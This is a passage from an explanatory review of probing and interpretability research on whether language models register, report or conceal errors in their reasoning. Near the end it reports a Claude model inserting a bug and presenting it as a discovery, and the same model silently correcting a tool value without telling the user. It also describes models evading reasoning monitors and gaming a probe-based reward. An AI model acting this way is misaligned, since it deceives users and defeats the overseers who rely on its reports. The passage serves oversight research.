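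They also report that signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking, appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but their counts show a weaker pattern. The probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux. Those traces had one such sign for every 50 steps, compared with one for every 22 in the others.

The study provides a check on the assembled-answer explanation. Linear probes on single tokens did no better than chance, and only probes that combined the hidden states of many tokens worked. But on easy questions the model usually gave the same answer when cut off early, so the model, and not just the probe, could combine the information. The equivalent test for wrong steps is to ask the model directly whether a step is true. When Ni and colleagues did that with Qwen3-8B, the answers were barely better than guessing.

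These experiments tested final answers rather than critiques, but a verdict is also a choice among a few options. Zhou and colleagues found signs of early verdicts, both approvals and rejections. In one critique, Qwen3-8B rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area on the grounds that the diagram's labels were unclear. When steered towards leniency, it accepted the same labels. If critiques work like multiple-choice answers, the written reasoning should matter least on steps the model finds easy, which may be why the model approves mistakes in schoolchildren's problems.

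### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which of a model's internal contents it can report at all. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed a vector that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. The calculation starts from

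J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the hidden state at one layer, and h_final is the last layer's state at the same token or a later one. J describes how a small change in h changes h_final, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The score of each word is then

scores = W · norm(J h)

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into word scores, and norm is its usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those that h makes the model most ready to say.

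Typically only about 25 of these word vectors are clearly active at once, and they explain less than 10% of the variation in hidden states. To test whether reports depend on this small part, the researchers had Claude think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's vector into a part made of word vectors, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they replaced the small part with another item's, the new item became one of Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder instead, scaled to the same strength, had this effect in only 5% of trials.

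A probe can use the whole hidden state, so it may detect information in the large part that has little influence on what the model reports. Line lengths illustrate this. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the high-scoring words. Replacing the word vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. The same replacement then changed the answer to 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

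Claude therefore uses the line length but doesn't have it ready to report until a question calls for it. If error signals worked this way, a specific question about a step would reveal errors that a general request for a critique misses. The near-chance result from Ni and colleagues suggests that many error signals don't work this way, at least in Qwen3-8B.

Error-related content can be ready to report. In one published example, Claude registers a bug in code it was asked to read. But the method covers only concepts that fit into one token, and it works poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether Claude calculates with small numbers outside the reportable part or whether the vectors for those numbers are simply inaccurate. These limits make the method hard to apply to the arithmetic mistakes that most probing studies examine.

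In Claude Opus 4.5, the method did track the intermediate results of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 somewhat later, and 49 only near the end. Larger models may therefore also compute some results too late for an early check.

Researchers could split an error probe's weights in the same way. If the probe still worked using only the reportable part of the hidden state, the model should be able to say that the step is wrong. If the probe needed the rest of the hidden state, the explanation that the signal goes unread would be more plausible.

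### Training that favours approval

Boppana and colleagues suggest that reasoning models don't report the answers they reach early because training rewards them for the right final answer and gives no extra reward for stating it early or briefly. They don't test this, and it doesn't explain why a model would approve an error in a critique.

Training could also have rewarded approval directly, and Gemma's strong bias towards "correct" in the trivia study is consistent with that. But a pure bias can't explain a gap that remains at matched false-flag rates. To produce that gap, training would also have to make the verdicts less sensitive to the evidence.

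Chen and colleagues showed that rewards can change verdicts but didn't measure what a probe could detect. Fitting probes before and after their training, as suggested in the previous section, would also test this explanation.

### What "knows" would require

A model can know the right answer without registering that a step is wrong, so the common summary of these findings, "the model knows the step is wrong", can be inaccurate. The small models in the addition study can add 5 and 8 but don't register that a solution that gives the sum as 16 is wrong. Similarly, a proofreader may know how to spell "receive" and still miss "recieve" on a page.

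Knowing that a step is wrong requires more than a readable signal. The signal should also affect the model's behaviour, such as whether it objects or revises. The judgement should stay fairly consistent when the researcher rewords the question or asks for the answer in another format.

| Case | Signal in the hidden states | Effect on behaviour | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's trivia answers | Predicts the verdict | Patching changes the verdict | Gemma changes 27% of the errors it had just accepted |
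| The farmer's 30-day week | Probe puts the chance of an error at 0.932 | Steering across many problems changed accuracy little | Only one confidence rating |
| Errors that Goel and colleagues injected | Almost perfect detection, perhaps of odd numbers | A recheck instruction fixed nothing in Qwen2.5-3B | Stated confidence unrelated to errors |
| Same wrong sum in both places | Correct sum readable in later layers | Verdict ignores it | Right sum when completing the equation, "valid" when judging it |

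Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, so its internal assessment influences what it does next. But when Gemma accepts a wrong answer, its assessment is usually wrong too, so there is usually no hidden knowledge to report.

For the farmer's problem, the evidence shows only that a probe gave the trace a high error score, which might partly reflect the problem's difficulty. The bandage step has no probe score. A careful report would state that a probe separates wrong steps from right ones in this model's hidden states, and then give the evidence that the model uses the signal.

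### What "conceals" would require

"Conceals" is a stronger claim than "knows" because it implies that the model registered the error, could have reported it, and left it out to mislead the reader. A probe can provide evidence that the model registered the error, but none of the probing results shows intent. Yuan and colleagues use "conceals" for a difference between a probe and a word-count classifier, which could arise in any of the four ways in the table at the start of this section.

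Varying whether reporting an error lowers the model's reward would provide better evidence. If the model reported errors when there was no penalty but omitted the same errors when there was one, concealment would be a reasonable explanation, provided that it could still find the errors in both conditions.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' cases is closer to concealment. In a safety test, a tool returned a wrong value to Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude used the correct value instead without telling the user. Claude must have registered the problem in some form, because it replaced the value. The word "secret" scored high just after the wrong output, but "hiding" had already scored high before the tool returned anything, which the researchers attribute to a system prompt that described tool calls as private. These scores alone therefore don't show why Claude didn't report the error.

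In another of their cases, the same model failed to find a bug in a codebase, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The model's actions are the evidence of deception here, and the internal readouts, which included "fake", add detail about when the plan took shape.

### Relying on written critiques

How much a clean critique tells a reader depends on how often the model approves flawed work. On the proofs collected by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and 62.1% of the invalid ones. If half the proofs are valid, the chance that an accepted one is valid is

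0.964 / (0.964 + 0.621) = 0.61

For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 0.75. Approval by Claude raises the chance that a proof is valid from 50% to only 61%. An objection is more informative. When Claude rejects a proof, the chance that it is invalid is 0.379 / (0.379 + 0.036), or 91%, and for GPT-5.5 it is 78%. Readers can also check an objection by hand if it names a step. Both models would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

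For calculations, the addition study suggests a better check than asking for a critique. The user can remove the result of a step, have the model compute it again, and use a script to compare the two results. This prevents the model from approving a number just because it matches another one on the page. It won't help with steps that aren't calculations, or when the model repeats its mistake.

A probe requires the model's hidden states, so users with only a chat window or text interface can't run one. They could give the text to an open-weight model and probe that, but the result would show what the second model registers, not what the model that wrote the critique registered. Written reasoning may also become a less useful substitute, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, based largely on tests that instructed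 the model to evade monitoring.

A company that does have access might be tempted to use the probe's score as a training reward, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. This could make the probe unreliable, because the model can lower its score without making fewer mistakes. Take the earlier toy trace, with standardized values of 1 and −0.5 and an error score of σ(1.3) = 0.79. Suppose the first number reflects the error and the second reflects only the style of the text. Raising the second number to 2 gives

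1.2 × 1 + (−0.8) × 2 − 0.3 = −0.7

and σ(−0.7) is about 0.33. The trace now passes a cut-off of 0.5 with its error intact. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of a similar risk with written reasoning, where penalizing what a monitor flags can promote obfuscation.

Anyone who trains a model on a probe's score should therefore keep a set of labelled errors out of the training, then use it to test both the old probe and a new one fitted to the retrained model. If only the new probe works, the signal has moved. If neither works, the hidden states may no longer separate wrong steps from right ones in any way that kind of probe can find. The share of wrong steps must also be measured independently of the probe, because the probe's error score can fall without the model making fewer mistakes.
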